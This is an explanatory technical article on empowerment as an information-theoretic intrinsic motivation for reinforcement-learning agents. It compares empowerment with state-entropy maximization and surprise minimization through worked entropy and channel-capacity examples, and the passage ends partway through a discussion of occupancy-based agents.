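# Empowerment as outcome entropy minus outcome entropy given actions

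## Three objectives: spreading out, avoiding surprise, and keeping control

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes afterwards. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Researchers class it as an intrinsic motivation, of which curiosity is a familiar human example. An agent can compute such goals from its own actions and observations, without anyone giving it a task or a score.

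Two simpler objectives in this family encourage opposite behavior. State-entropy maximization trains an agent to spread its time as evenly as it can over the situations it could be in. Surprise minimization trains an agent to stay in situations it has come to expect. Several authors describe empowerment in terms that seem to combine the two, as a drive for outcomes that are both varied and predictable. Whether that description is accurate depends on exactly what each objective rewards, so the definitions come first.

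### The agent and its environment

All three objectives fit a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. An action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state in a deterministic environment, but can lead to any of several in a noisy one.

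A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. For a cleaning robot in a flat, the rooms are the states and the doorways are the actions. A slippery threshold that sometimes sends the robot back adds noise. The robot's policy might be "leave by a random door" or "stay in the kitchen". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward under a reward function written by a designer. The objectives below don't use a designer's reward.

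The outcome, written S′, is the state or observation that follows an action or a sequence of actions. It is an observation when the agent sees only a sensor reading and not the full state.

### Surprise, entropy and information

The surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability that some model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, and any face of a fair die has log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A gambler who believes that a coin lands heads nine times in ten gets 0.15 bits of surprise from heads and 3.32 bits from tails, even if the coin is actually fair, because surprise depends on the model's probabilities.

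Entropy is the average surprise of a random quantity X to someone who has the right probabilities:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. A coin that actually lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy is high when probability is spread evenly over many possibilities and low when it is concentrated on a few. A wrong model raises the average surprise. If our gambler watches a fair coin, the average is 1.74 bits per toss instead of 1. No model can bring the average surprise below the entropy.

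Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average surprise that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and announces only whether the number is odd or even. Three faces remain possible, so the remaining entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The announcement removed exactly 1 bit, and that reduction is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is symmetric. Knowing the number also removes 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is odd or even.

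Channel capacity comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A sender chooses a signal X, a receiver gets Y, and the channel is the set of probabilities p(y|x) that connect them. Imagine that a person lays a coin on a table with either side up, and that a jolt then turns it over one time in ten. If the person always lays it heads up, its final position carries no information about a choice, because there was no choice. If the person lays it heads up half the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and no other mixture does better. The capacity of this channel is therefore 0.53 bits:

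C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Capacity has a direction, unlike mutual information. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, capacity assumes complete control over the input, which makes it a causal quantity.

### Spreading out

What should an agent learn when nobody has told it what to do? Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed that it should learn a policy that visits the states as evenly as possible. They start from the distribution of states that a policy induces over time,

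d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s | π),

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The objective is then

max over π of H(d_π).

A robot that divides its time equally among eight rooms scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One that never leaves the kitchen scores zero.

Their algorithm reaches such behaviour through a series of temporary rewards. It starts with an arbitrary policy and estimates how often that policy visits each state. It uses the estimate to compute a reward for every state, which is large where visits are rare. A planner finds a policy that does well on this reward, the algorithm adds that policy to a growing mixture with a small weight, and the cycle repeats. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture's entropy comes close to the best attainable.

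The temporary reward for each state is the slope of the entropy with respect to that state's probability. This equals −log d(s) minus a constant, apart from a small correction that keeps it finite for states with no visits. The planner's reward for a state is therefore that state's surprise under a model of where the agent has been so far.

### Avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the sign around. They took their cue from living things, which spend much of their effort keeping disorder out (people build houses against the weather, for instance), and they asked whether the same motive could teach an artificial agent useful behaviour. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Its reward is

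r = log p_θ(s′),

the log-probability of the new state under a density model p_θ that the algorithm has fitted to the states of the current episode. After scoring the new state, the algorithm adds it to the record and refits the model. In the basic version the record starts afresh with each episode. The model can be quite crude, such as a normal distribution, and the policy receives its parameters as an extra input, because the reward for a state changes as the model does.

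The average of −log p_θ(s′) is the average surprise under a fitted model. As in the gambler example, it can never be lower than the true entropy of the states. An agent that reduces its average surprise therefore lowers an upper bound on this entropy, and the bound equals the entropy when the model is accurate.

The agent has to look ahead because its actions change both the state and the model. In one test environment, a haunted house with pursuing enemies, it must pass through doors in unfamiliar places to reach a safe room, accepting more surprise early in the episode for less later. Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose environments where disruptive things happen whether or not the agent acts. In these environments, SMiRL agents learned without any task reward to play Tetris, shoot enemies in the video game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff.

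In a placid environment, an agent learns much less from the same reward because it can keep its surprise low by doing almost nothing. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the "dark room problem", in which the agent finds a place where nothing unpredictable happens and stays there. Agents that seek novelty have a corresponding weakness, the "noisy-TV problem", in which they keep attending to random noise that they can never learn to predict.

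### Keeping control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv began with examples in which, they argued, the advantage lies in being able to do many different things if one wanted to. Othello players do well to keep many moves available, money widens the range of things a person can do, and a chimpanzee's rank in its group widens its choice of mates. These examples have little to do with seeking novelty or avoiding surprise. They summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

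To make that precise, they treated the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions, A = (A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}), and n steps later it reads the outcome S′ from its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The number n is the horizon. The action sequence is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all of it in advance and does not react to what it sees on the way. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same perceived result, empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart, empowerment is 1 bit.

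Their simplest test was an endless grid on which an agent can move one cell in four directions or stand still, and always knows its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 different cells. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is about 2.32 bits for one step (log₂ 5) and 5.93 bits for five (log₂ 61). They then put a box on the grid. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits. Although the formula includes nothing specific to boxes, a box that the agent can push and see raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent then controls the box's position as well as its own.

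Because of the maximization, empowerment describes what the agent could do rather than what it does. It assigns a value to each situation, and an agent guided by it moves towards situations with higher values. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines empowerment for a specific starting state, and later authors generally use this version. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls it maximum potential empowerment, to distinguish it from the control that a particular policy exerts.

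### How empowerment came to look like two drives

The 2005 paper contains no mention of a drive for variety joined to a drive for predictability. Its formula is a single sum, and its authors explain it as the amount of information that an agent can inject into the world and later recapture. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, which they had first submitted in 2010, wrote the quantity out as a difference of two entropies. In the notation used here, it is the maximum over p(a) of

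H(S′) − H(S′|A),

the outcome entropy minus the residual entropy that remains once the action is known. Both terms refer to outcomes from one given starting state. Jung and colleagues had a practical reason for this form, as they were working out how to compute empowerment when states vary continuously. But once the formula stands there as a difference, it is tempting to read each term as a motive.

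Psychology offered motives for seeking variety and for avoiding noise and futility. *Empowerment*, a survey chapter by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes empowerment as how far an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites some older ideas behind it. On variety, it cites Heinz von Foerster's maxim that one should act so as to increase the number of choices. It also cites the psychologist Oesterreich's view that different actions should lead to perceivably different outcomes. On noise and futility, it cites Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness for the point that people learn to avoid conditions in which their actions have random effects or none.

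Later papers explain the two terms together. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) presents a generalized form of empowerment as an incentive to influence the environment in many ways while avoiding actions without a predictable effect. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) writes that an agent that maximizes empowerment maximizes the variety of its observations while ensuring that they remain controllable. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) writes that a high H(S′) means the agent can reach a diverse set of future states, and that subtracting H(S′|A) encourages actions whose outcomes it can predict.

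This reading is puzzling when set beside the other two objectives. Hazan and colleagues reward a state for being improbable under a model of past visits, while Berseth and colleagues reward it for being probable. Berseth and colleagues cite the earlier work and say that their own method "aims to do the opposite". If both rewards used the same model and an agent added them, the sum would be constant, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one state to another.

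Some researchers who wanted agents to seek both variety and predictability have kept the two drives separate. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) sets two policies against each other, one trained to create surprise and the other to reduce it. Another design gives a single agent two sets of skills, one for each purpose. Empowerment is a single number computed from one channel, yet its defenders say it favours both variety and predictability. Kiefer notes that maximizing the variety of observations seems, at first sight, to conflict with keeping them unsurprising. If one objective raises the entropy of the states an agent visits and another lowers it, in what sense could empowerment do both?

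## How outcome entropy divides into a controlled part and a residual part

Empowerment can seem to favour both variety and predictability because its first term is the total entropy of outcomes, and its second term subtracts the part that remains when the actions are known. A derivation for a single starting state shows this.

Suppose an agent is in state s and draws its action from a distribution p(a). The environment supplies p(s′|a), the probability of each outcome after each action. (The symbol s drops out of the notation because the starting state never changes.) Now imagine two people watching. The first knows p(a) and how the environment works but can't see which action the agent takes, so she expects outcome s′ with probability

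p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a), summed over the actions.

Her surprise when s′ occurs is −log p(s′). The second person also sees the action, and his surprise is −log p(s′|a). Each pair of action and outcome occurs with probability p(a) p(s′|a), so their average surprises are

H(S′) = −Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log p(s′)

H(S′|A) = −Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log p(s′|a).

Both sums run over the same pairs with the same weights. Subtracting the second from the first, term by term, gives

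H(S′) − H(S′|A) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log [p(s′|a) / p(s′)] = I(A;S′).

The logarithm on the right is how much less surprising the outcome is when the action is known. Belikov notes that it can be negative for a single event, although its average never is. For example, if a robot sets off east on a slippery floor and ends up north, someone who saw it set off will be more surprised than someone who didn't.

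A can also stand for a sequence of actions, as it does in n-step empowerment, but then the sequence has to be treated as a single variable. Belikov describes an environment in which an agent makes two binary choices, then sees a 1 if they differed and a 0 if they matched. If both choices are coin flips, neither one alone carries any information about the final observation, but together they determine it and so carry 1 bit.

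### Why the starting state has to stay fixed

Belikov warns that dropping the condition on the current state gives a different and possibly degenerate objective. In the example, an agent always turns left in one room and right in another. Suppose it starts in each room half the time and the two turns lead to different places. When the two rooms are pooled, its action predicts the outcome perfectly and carries 1 bit of information about it, but only because the action reveals which room the agent is in. Within either room, the agent always takes the same action, so the action carries no information.

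Pooling can also make the figure too low. If a button toggles a lamp, an agent has 1 bit of control from either state, since the agent can choose whether to press it. But if the lamp is equally likely to have started on or off, and we don't know which, knowing whether the agent pressed the button doesn't help us predict the result, so the pooled figure is zero. Salge and colleagues cite a proof that this "context-free" empowerment never exceeds the average of the state-by-state values.

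A third variant takes the entropy of outcomes pooled over all starting states and subtracts the entropy that remains once both state and action are known. Belikov shows that the result equals I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S), where the first term measures only how well the present state predicts the next one. Consider a night guard who always walks the same round of eight rooms. The pooled outcomes have 3 bits of entropy and each next room is certain, so the guard scores 3 bits. All of them come from I(S;S′), and none from the guard's choice of action.

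Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, use the labels "diversity" and "unpredictability" for the two terms of a related quantity, predictive information, which is the mutual information between past and future sensor readings. The guard would get the full 3 bits on that measure too. For empowerment, they call H(S′|A) "unactionable" sensory information, which the agent can see but not affect, such as a box that a robot can see but not move. From a known starting state, this example works only if something else might move the box, since a box that is certain to stay put adds nothing to either entropy. Because mutual information is symmetric, I(A;S′) also equals H(A) − H(A|S′), and they interpret H(A|S′) as actions that the agent can't perceive, such as pushing a box that its sensors don't register.

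### Control plus residual

Write I for the mutual information and R for the residual entropy H(S′|A). The derivation then becomes

H(S′) = I + R.

I is the part of the outcome entropy that disappears for someone who learns the action, and R is the part that doesn't.

We can compare three simple agents that each score a situation by its next outcome alone, with the action distribution held fixed. (The methods of Hazan and colleagues and of Berseth and colleagues instead score the states an agent visits over time.) A pure entropy seeker scores H(S′), so it gains as much from an extra bit of noise as from an extra bit of control. A pure entropy minimizer scores −H(S′) and loses equally from both. An agent that scores H(S′) − H(S′|A) gains only from control, because R has no weight in its score.

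H(S′) already includes the residual R, so subtracting R only takes it back out and doesn't penalize unpredictability. Similarly, a shopkeeper subtracts sales tax from the day's takings because that money never belonged to the shop, rather than to discourage sales of taxed goods.

Putting an adjustable weight λ on the second term shows what a real dislike of noise would look like:

H(S′) − λH(S′|A) = I + (1 − λ)R.

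At λ = 0 this is the entropy seeker's score, which counts noise in full. At λ = 1 noise adds nothing to the score. R gets a negative weight only when λ is above 1, and an agent would then give up some control to reduce noise.

The table below applies the formula to a robot that can step to any of four neighbouring cells and chooses each with equal probability. In the first room, every step works. In the second, every step also works, but the robot can see a screen that switches at random to one of eight pictures. The third room has no screen, but its floor is slippery, so a step reaches the intended cell 80% of the time and otherwise ends in one of the other three with equal probability. The fourth is a sealed, dark room where nothing ever changes. All figures are in bits.

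| Setting | H(S′), the score at λ = 0 | R | I, the score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable moves | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The same moves and a random screen | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Four slippery moves | 2 | 1.04 | 0.96 | −0.08 |
| Sealed dark cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy seeker scores highest in front of the screen. At λ = 1 the screen makes no difference. At λ = 2 the sealed cell scores higher than the room with the screen, even though the robot has 2 bits of control in that room and none in the cell. Empowerment can't rank the cell above the room, because mutual information is never negative and a place where the robot has no control scores zero.

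Some researchers deliberately reward noise. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) presents the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent spreads itself over as many paths of actions and states as it can. Kiefer writes the objective as a weighted sum of two entropies, that of the agent's choice of action and that of the next state once the action is known. The second entropy is R, so a larger R raises the objective. Suppose that one action leads at random to either of two states, that another always leads to a third state, and that the future looks the same from all three. Under the occupancy principle, the agent takes the random action two-thirds of the time and so reaches each state equally often. An agent that maximized I would take each action half the time, because it can always tell from the result which action it took, and the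 extra randomness of one action adds nothing to I.

### Noise that hides the action

The screen and the slippery floor both add residual entropy, but only the floor reduces control. The picture on the screen is independent of the move. There are 32 equally likely combinations of cell and picture, so the outcome entropy is 5 bits. Once the move is known, eight equally likely pictures remain, so the residual entropy is 3 bits. The difference is 2 bits, the same as without the screen.

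On the slippery floor the outcome is still one of four cells, so outcome entropy is at most 2 bits. The slips account for 1.04 bits, which leaves at most 0.96 bits under the robot's control. Averaging over individual events gives the same figure. When the robot lands where it meant to, knowing the action reduces an observer's surprise by log₂(0.8/0.25) = 1.68 bits. When it slips, knowing the action increases the surprise by 1.91 bits. Weighted 80 to 20, the average reduction is 0.96 bits. Noise lowers empowerment when it makes the outcomes of different actions harder to tell apart, which depends on more than the amount of noise.

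*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) proves a general version of the result for the screen. In its form of empowerment, the agent chooses among skills, meaning policies that a code selects, instead of fixed sequences of actions. The paper splits the state into a part x that matters for control and a part e that neither responds to actions nor influences x. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information x and e together carry about the skill equals the information in e plus the information x adds once e is known. The first term is zero because the skill has no effect on e. The second is harder to analyze because an agent can react to e, for instance by turning left whenever the screen shows a cat, which makes x and e correlated. The paper shows that such reactions never raise the maximum mutual information, so empowerment over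 the full state equals empowerment over x alone.

Their theorem guarantees that some optimal set of skills ignores e, though other optimal sets may not. In experiments, they added random dimensions to what agents observed in a maze, a simulated walking robot and a simulated kitchen, and trained the agents with an existing method for learning skills. The agents' learned representations varied roughly a thousand times as much, or more, with the relevant dimensions as with the random ones.

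Some things outside the agent's control don't belong in e. A door that locks and unlocks itself doesn't respond to the agent, but Bastankhah and colleagues would count it as part of x because it changes what the agent's moves can achieve.

Whether noise hides an action also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor had a sensor that measured the angle by which it veered off course at each step. The outcome would then consist of a cell and a reading. Residual entropy would still be 1.04 bits, but outcome entropy would rise to 3.04, and the mutual information would return to 2 bits, because the cell and the reading together reveal the intended step. The slips, which halved the robot's empowerment without the sensor, would no longer reduce it. The recovered bits may not amount to power, though, because the robot would still end up in the wrong cell one time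 in five.

### How often to use each action

So far, the robot has chosen each move with equal probability. Empowerment is the mutual information under the action distribution that maximizes it, and equal probabilities can give much less.

Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks evenly among the actions, it reaches the second state 1% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats, or less than a tenth of a bit. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) Yet the agent can choose which of the two states it reaches. If it gives half the probability to the last action and divides the other half among the remaining 99 in any way, the mutual information rises to 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

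Longer horizons make this dilution worse. Another example from Jung and colleagues has two actions and three states, one of which the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, the two actions lead to different outcomes, but many of the 32 possible five-step action sequences end in the state the agent can't leave. Jung and colleagues report the exponential of the mutual information, which can be read as an effective number of outcomes. It falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five when all sequences are equally likely, but stays at 2 with the best distribution over sequences.

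When actions are noisy, the best distribution over actions is harder to guess. Suppose action a always leads to outcome 1, and action b leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability. If the agent uses each action half the time, outcome 2 has a probability of 1/4 and the mutual information is 0.811 − 0.500 = 0.311 bits. The mutual information is highest when the agent uses b two-fifths of the time, which gives 0.722 − 0.400 = 0.322 bits.

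The agent uses b less than half the time because half of b's results are the same as a's, rather than because b is random. The random action in the occupancy example got a full half share because it had outcomes of its own. The share also depends on λ. H(S′) − λH(S′|A) is highest when the agent uses b a fraction 2/(1 + 4^λ) of the time, which is all of the time at λ = 0, two-fifths at λ = 1, and about 12% at λ = 2.

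To check that two-fifths is right, it helps to group the mutual information by action:

I(A;S′) = Σ p(a) D(a), where D(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log [p(s′|a) / p(s′)].

D(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes of action a and the average outcome distribution p(s′), so it is large when the action's outcomes differ greatly from the average. If one action has a larger divergence than another, the agent can increase the mutual information between actions and outcomes by using it more. As it does so, the average moves towards that action's outcomes and the action's advantage shrinks. *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) gives the condition that holds at the maximum: every action in use has a divergence equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a larger one. Any action distribution that meets this condition is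 optimal.

In the example, the average outcome distribution is 0.8 for outcome 1 and 0.2 for outcome 2. The divergence of a is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322 bits. The divergence of b is ½ log₂(0.5/0.8) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.2), which is also 0.322 bits.

The usual way to find the best distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972:

1. Start with an even distribution over actions. Any other will do if it gives every action some probability, since an action that starts at zero stays there.
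2. Compute the average outcome distribution and the divergence D(a) of each action from it, in nats.
3. Multiply each p(a) by e^D(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate Σ p(a) D(a) changes by less than some chosen tolerance.

For the two actions above, the share of b falls from 50% to 46% in the first round and to 44% in the second, and it eventually converges to 40%. Nakagawa and colleagues quote Suguru Arimoto's result that, after N rounds starting from equal shares, the error in the capacity estimate is at most (log m − H(A*))/N, where m is the number of actions and H(A*) is the entropy of the best action distribution. In this example, the error is less than 0.003 bits after ten rounds.

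Their examples, with three actions and three outcomes, show how little an extra option can add to empowerment. The first action produces outcome 1 with a probability of 80% and each of the others with 10%. The second does the same for outcome 2. The third produces outcome 3 half the time and otherwise outcome 1 or 2, equally often. The best distribution uses this third action 13.8% of the time, and the capacity is 0.47 bits, compared with 0.45 for the first two actions alone. If the third action produces outcome 3 only 30% of the time, the best distribution never uses it. A count of options would still include it, and it is three times as likely as either of the others to produce outcome 3, but it adds nothing to empowerment. The borderline between using the third action and leaving it out is at about 40%. There the error in the algorithm's action distribution shrinks only in proportion to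 1/N, where N is the number of iterations, instead of exponentially.

### Environments without noise

In a deterministic environment, someone who knows the action is never surprised by the result. R is zero whatever the action distribution, and I equals H(S′). Empowerment is then simply the largest outcome entropy that the agent can produce. Entropy is largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, so with k reachable outcomes, as Salge and colleagues show,

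E = log₂ k.

This is why empowerment on an endless grid is the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. An agent generally has to choose its action sequences unevenly to attain this value. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that choosing actions evenly won't in general reach the end states evenly unless every sequence ends somewhere different. On the grid, with five choices at each step, the agent has 25 two-step sequences but can reach only 13 cells. Five of the sequences end where they began, while one leads to the cell two steps north. Choosing evenly among the sequences gives 3.54 bits. The maximum is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, and a single round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm reaches it by dividing each sequence's probability by the number of sequences that share its end point.

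When R is zero, the λ term is also zero, so every member of the family gives the same score. The entropy seeker and the empowerment maximizer therefore rank all situations alike, and the entropy minimizer ranks them in reverse. Much of the early work on empowerment used grids and mazes where R is zero. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that something similar can happen when states vary continuously. If every outcome carries the same amount of random noise, R is the same in every state, and outcome entropy alone determines which states are best.

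The deterministic case also explains why people describe empowerment in terms of options. Klyubin and colleagues described it in 2008 as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism". Without noise, empowerment is exactly the logarithm of the number of options, as long as actions with the same visible result count as one option. With noise, 2 to the power of E gives an effective number of options. For the robot on the slippery floor this number is 1.95, so its four unreliable moves give it slightly less empowerment than two reliable ones would.

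## What the variety term rewards: outcomes within reach, not places visited

A robot in the middle of a large empty room can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. Its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, even if it never moves. The formula calculates outcome entropy using a hypothetical action distribution, the one that would carry the most information from actions to outcomes. The robot doesn't have to draw its real actions from that distribution.

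Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) note in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that their simulated empowerment maximizer scores each state with one distribution over action sequences, then chooses its next step by a different rule. Belikov likewise treats empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the policy. But Belikov also writes that when outcome entropy is high, the agent "visits a large and diverse set of states". This is accurate for an agent that draws its actions from the scoring distribution, but an agent that simply moves to high-scoring states may visit very few states.

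### Having options and using them

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. One policy climbs to the top, where many trails begin, and stays there. Another starts at the top and goes down, taking a different trail for each value of a code z. Each policy maximizes empowerment in a different sense.

The climber maximizes potential empowerment, the most control an agent could exert from a given state. The descending policy maximizes effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from its starting state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes potential empowerment as a measure of how good a state is, and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is from a particular state. Ji and colleagues trace the idea to Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action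 Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), and report that Capdepuy called effective empowerment "actualized empowerment".

In their notation, Z is the code that selects a skill and S₊ is the state the agent is in when a randomly timed clock stops. The potential empowerment of a state s is

E_pot(s) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s),

where π ranges over sets of skills. The climbing policy then treats this number as a reward and maximizes its discounted sum over time:

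max over π of E[Σ γᵗ E_pot(s_t)].

In this second formula, π is an ordinary policy with no code. At every step it receives the value of its current state, whether or not it uses the options available there.

Ji and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on an empty 5 × 5 grid, where the agent could move in four directions or stay in place. The potential policy walked to the central cell. Together, the skills that started from that cell covered all 25 cells.

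In another version, the agent started at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top, and could enter the areas on either side only if it carried the key. Under the potential policy, the agent walked up, fetched the key and came back to the middle square. Because the reward adds up over time, the agent had reason to take a detour that led to a better place to stay.

Skills that maximize effective empowerment spread out, but not necessarily evenly. Each skill gives a distribution over the agent's possible final states. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is a kind of radius. It is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from any achievable distribution to q, where q is the distribution that makes this largest divergence as small as possible. Every skill in an optimal set lies exactly that far from q, and the actions in an optimal distribution meet the same kind of condition.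 The skills therefore go to the extremes of what the agent can bring about, and the formula doesn't require any skills in between.

In papers, "maximizing empowerment" can refer to either quantity. Ji and colleagues observe that existing skill-learning methods maximize effective empowerment, and they know of no earlier work that maximized potential empowerment at scale in environments with many continuous dimensions.

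### Many next states in a small area

How much of its environment an agent covers depends on its actual behaviour over a long run. Let S be the agent's state at a randomly chosen moment of that run, and S′ its state one step later. Belikov gives the identity

H(S′) = H(S′|S) + I(S;S′).

The left side of the identity is the global state entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over all states. Hazan and colleagues maximize a discounted version of it. H(S′|S) is the local entropy, the uncertainty about the agent's next state given its present one. I(S;S′) is the information the present state carries about the next. The table applies the identity to four simple patterns of movement, with all figures in bits.

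| Behaviour | Local entropy H(S′\|S) | I(S;S′) | Global entropy H(S′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed round of eight rooms | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Back and forth between two cells | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random choice among five rooms that all connect | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Random steps on a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges join | 2.32 | 4.32 | 6.64 |

The night guard with a fixed round covers more rooms than the agent that chooses at random among five, although the guard's next room is always predictable. The random mover in the five rooms and the one on the grid have the same local entropy, and both have a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits wherever they stand, but the first covers five rooms and the second covers a hundred cells. This difference lies entirely in I(S;S′). On the grid, knowing the agent's current cell rules out 95 of the 100 possible next cells, while in the five connected rooms, knowing the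 current room rules out none of the possible next rooms.

Global entropy is never less than local entropy, because I(S;S′) is never negative. But this holds only when local entropy is computed from the moves the agent actually makes. Suppose a robot in the middle of a large grid shuttles between two cells. It can reach five cells at each step, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits, yet its local entropy is zero and its global entropy is 1 bit.

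### How far ahead, and with what feedback

The two random movers can differ in empowerment over a longer horizon. In two steps, the agent on the grid can reach 13 cells, which gives it 3.70 bits, while the agent in the five rooms still has 2.32 bits. The horizon also affects where an empowerment maximizer will settle.

In the empty 5 × 5 grid, each cell's score depends on how many cells are within n steps. At one step, the nine cells away from the walls tie, with five outcomes each. At four steps, only the central cell has all 25 cells within reach, which gives it 4.64 bits, while a corner has 15 cells and 3.91 bits. At eight steps, an agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores 4.64 bits. In a small enough world, looking further ahead can therefore leave the agent with no reason to prefer one cell over another.

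Ji and colleagues avoid this tie by making the stopping time random. After each step, the run stops with probability 1 − γ, so the effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. An agent heading for a distant cell may not have arrived when the run stops, and its position then reveals less about where it was going. Starting from a central cell keeps the journeys short. On an 8 × 8 grid with a wall across it, a discount of γ = 0.5 (about two steps) gave high values both at the gap in the wall and in the middle of each side. At γ = 0.95 (about 20 steps), the high values were at the gap.

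They also explain why a gap should score so well by comparing how many runs an agent should expect to need, starting from the same state each time, before one ends in a given target state. One count is for skills chosen at random, and the other is for a suitable skill used every time. Potential empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two expected counts, for the best set of skills. If random skills end in the garden one time in eight and the right skill does so every time, the right skill cuts the expected number of runs from eight to one, a factor of eight, or 3 bits. At a gap in a wall, the choice between left and right greatly affects how soon the agent reaches either side.

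Which outcomes are within reach also depends on whether the agent can react along the way, which the open-loop sequences of the original definition don't allow. Suppose a corridor has two doors to a garden, and one of them, picked at random, unlocks as the robot arrives. The outcome is whether the robot ends up in the corridor or the garden. If it has to choose its moves beforehand, it can get through only half the time. This is the same channel as in the earlier example with one certain and one random action, with a capacity of 0.32 bits. A closed-loop skill such as "take whichever door is open" works every time and raises empowerment to 1 bit. In a deterministic environment with a fixed horizon, feedback makes no difference, because the starting state and the skill determine every move in advance.

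When an agent can respond to feedback, its actions are no longer a safe measure of its control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues construct a case in which an agent's first action lands it at random in one of two states. In one state it then picks evenly between two actions, and in the other it always takes a third. The mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of states is 1 bit higher than the sum of the mutual information at each step. They use the case to show that mutual information doesn't add up over steps, but it also shows the problem with feedback. The extra bit arises because the second action reveals where the agent landed, so a reaction to chance would count as control over it. Ji and colleagues instead measure the information in the code z, which the agent receives before it starts acting.

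### Where empowerment maximizers went

The most direct comparison sets empowerment against the maximum occupancy principle, which makes an agent use its options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define the value of a state as the expected discounted sum, over all future steps, of

α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a).

The weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 apply, respectively, to the entropy of the agent's choices and to the residual entropy, here called transition entropy. An agent that always stays in the middle of the room gets no reward from the four moves it never makes. The best policy gives some probability to every available action, and more to those that lead to a varied future. Death is modeled as a state with only one available action forever, so it has no value and the agent avoids it.

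Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that α = 1 and β = −1 would approximate empowerment, because the agent would then favour varied actions with predictable results. Unlike empowerment, this approximation still rewards varied actions when they all lead to the same outcome. A panel of 100 buttons that do nothing offers 6.64 bits of action entropy at each step but no empowerment.

The main test environment had four rooms of 5 × 5 cells, joined by small openings, making 104 locations. Each room had food in one corner. Agents could move to any of the eight surrounding cells or stay put, lost a unit of energy per step, could store at most 100 units, and died at zero. With β = 0, the occupancy agent entered all four rooms in runs of 50,000 steps. It visited every location at least once unless the food provided very little energy. A random walker, which chose evenly among its available moves, died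 before covering much of the space.

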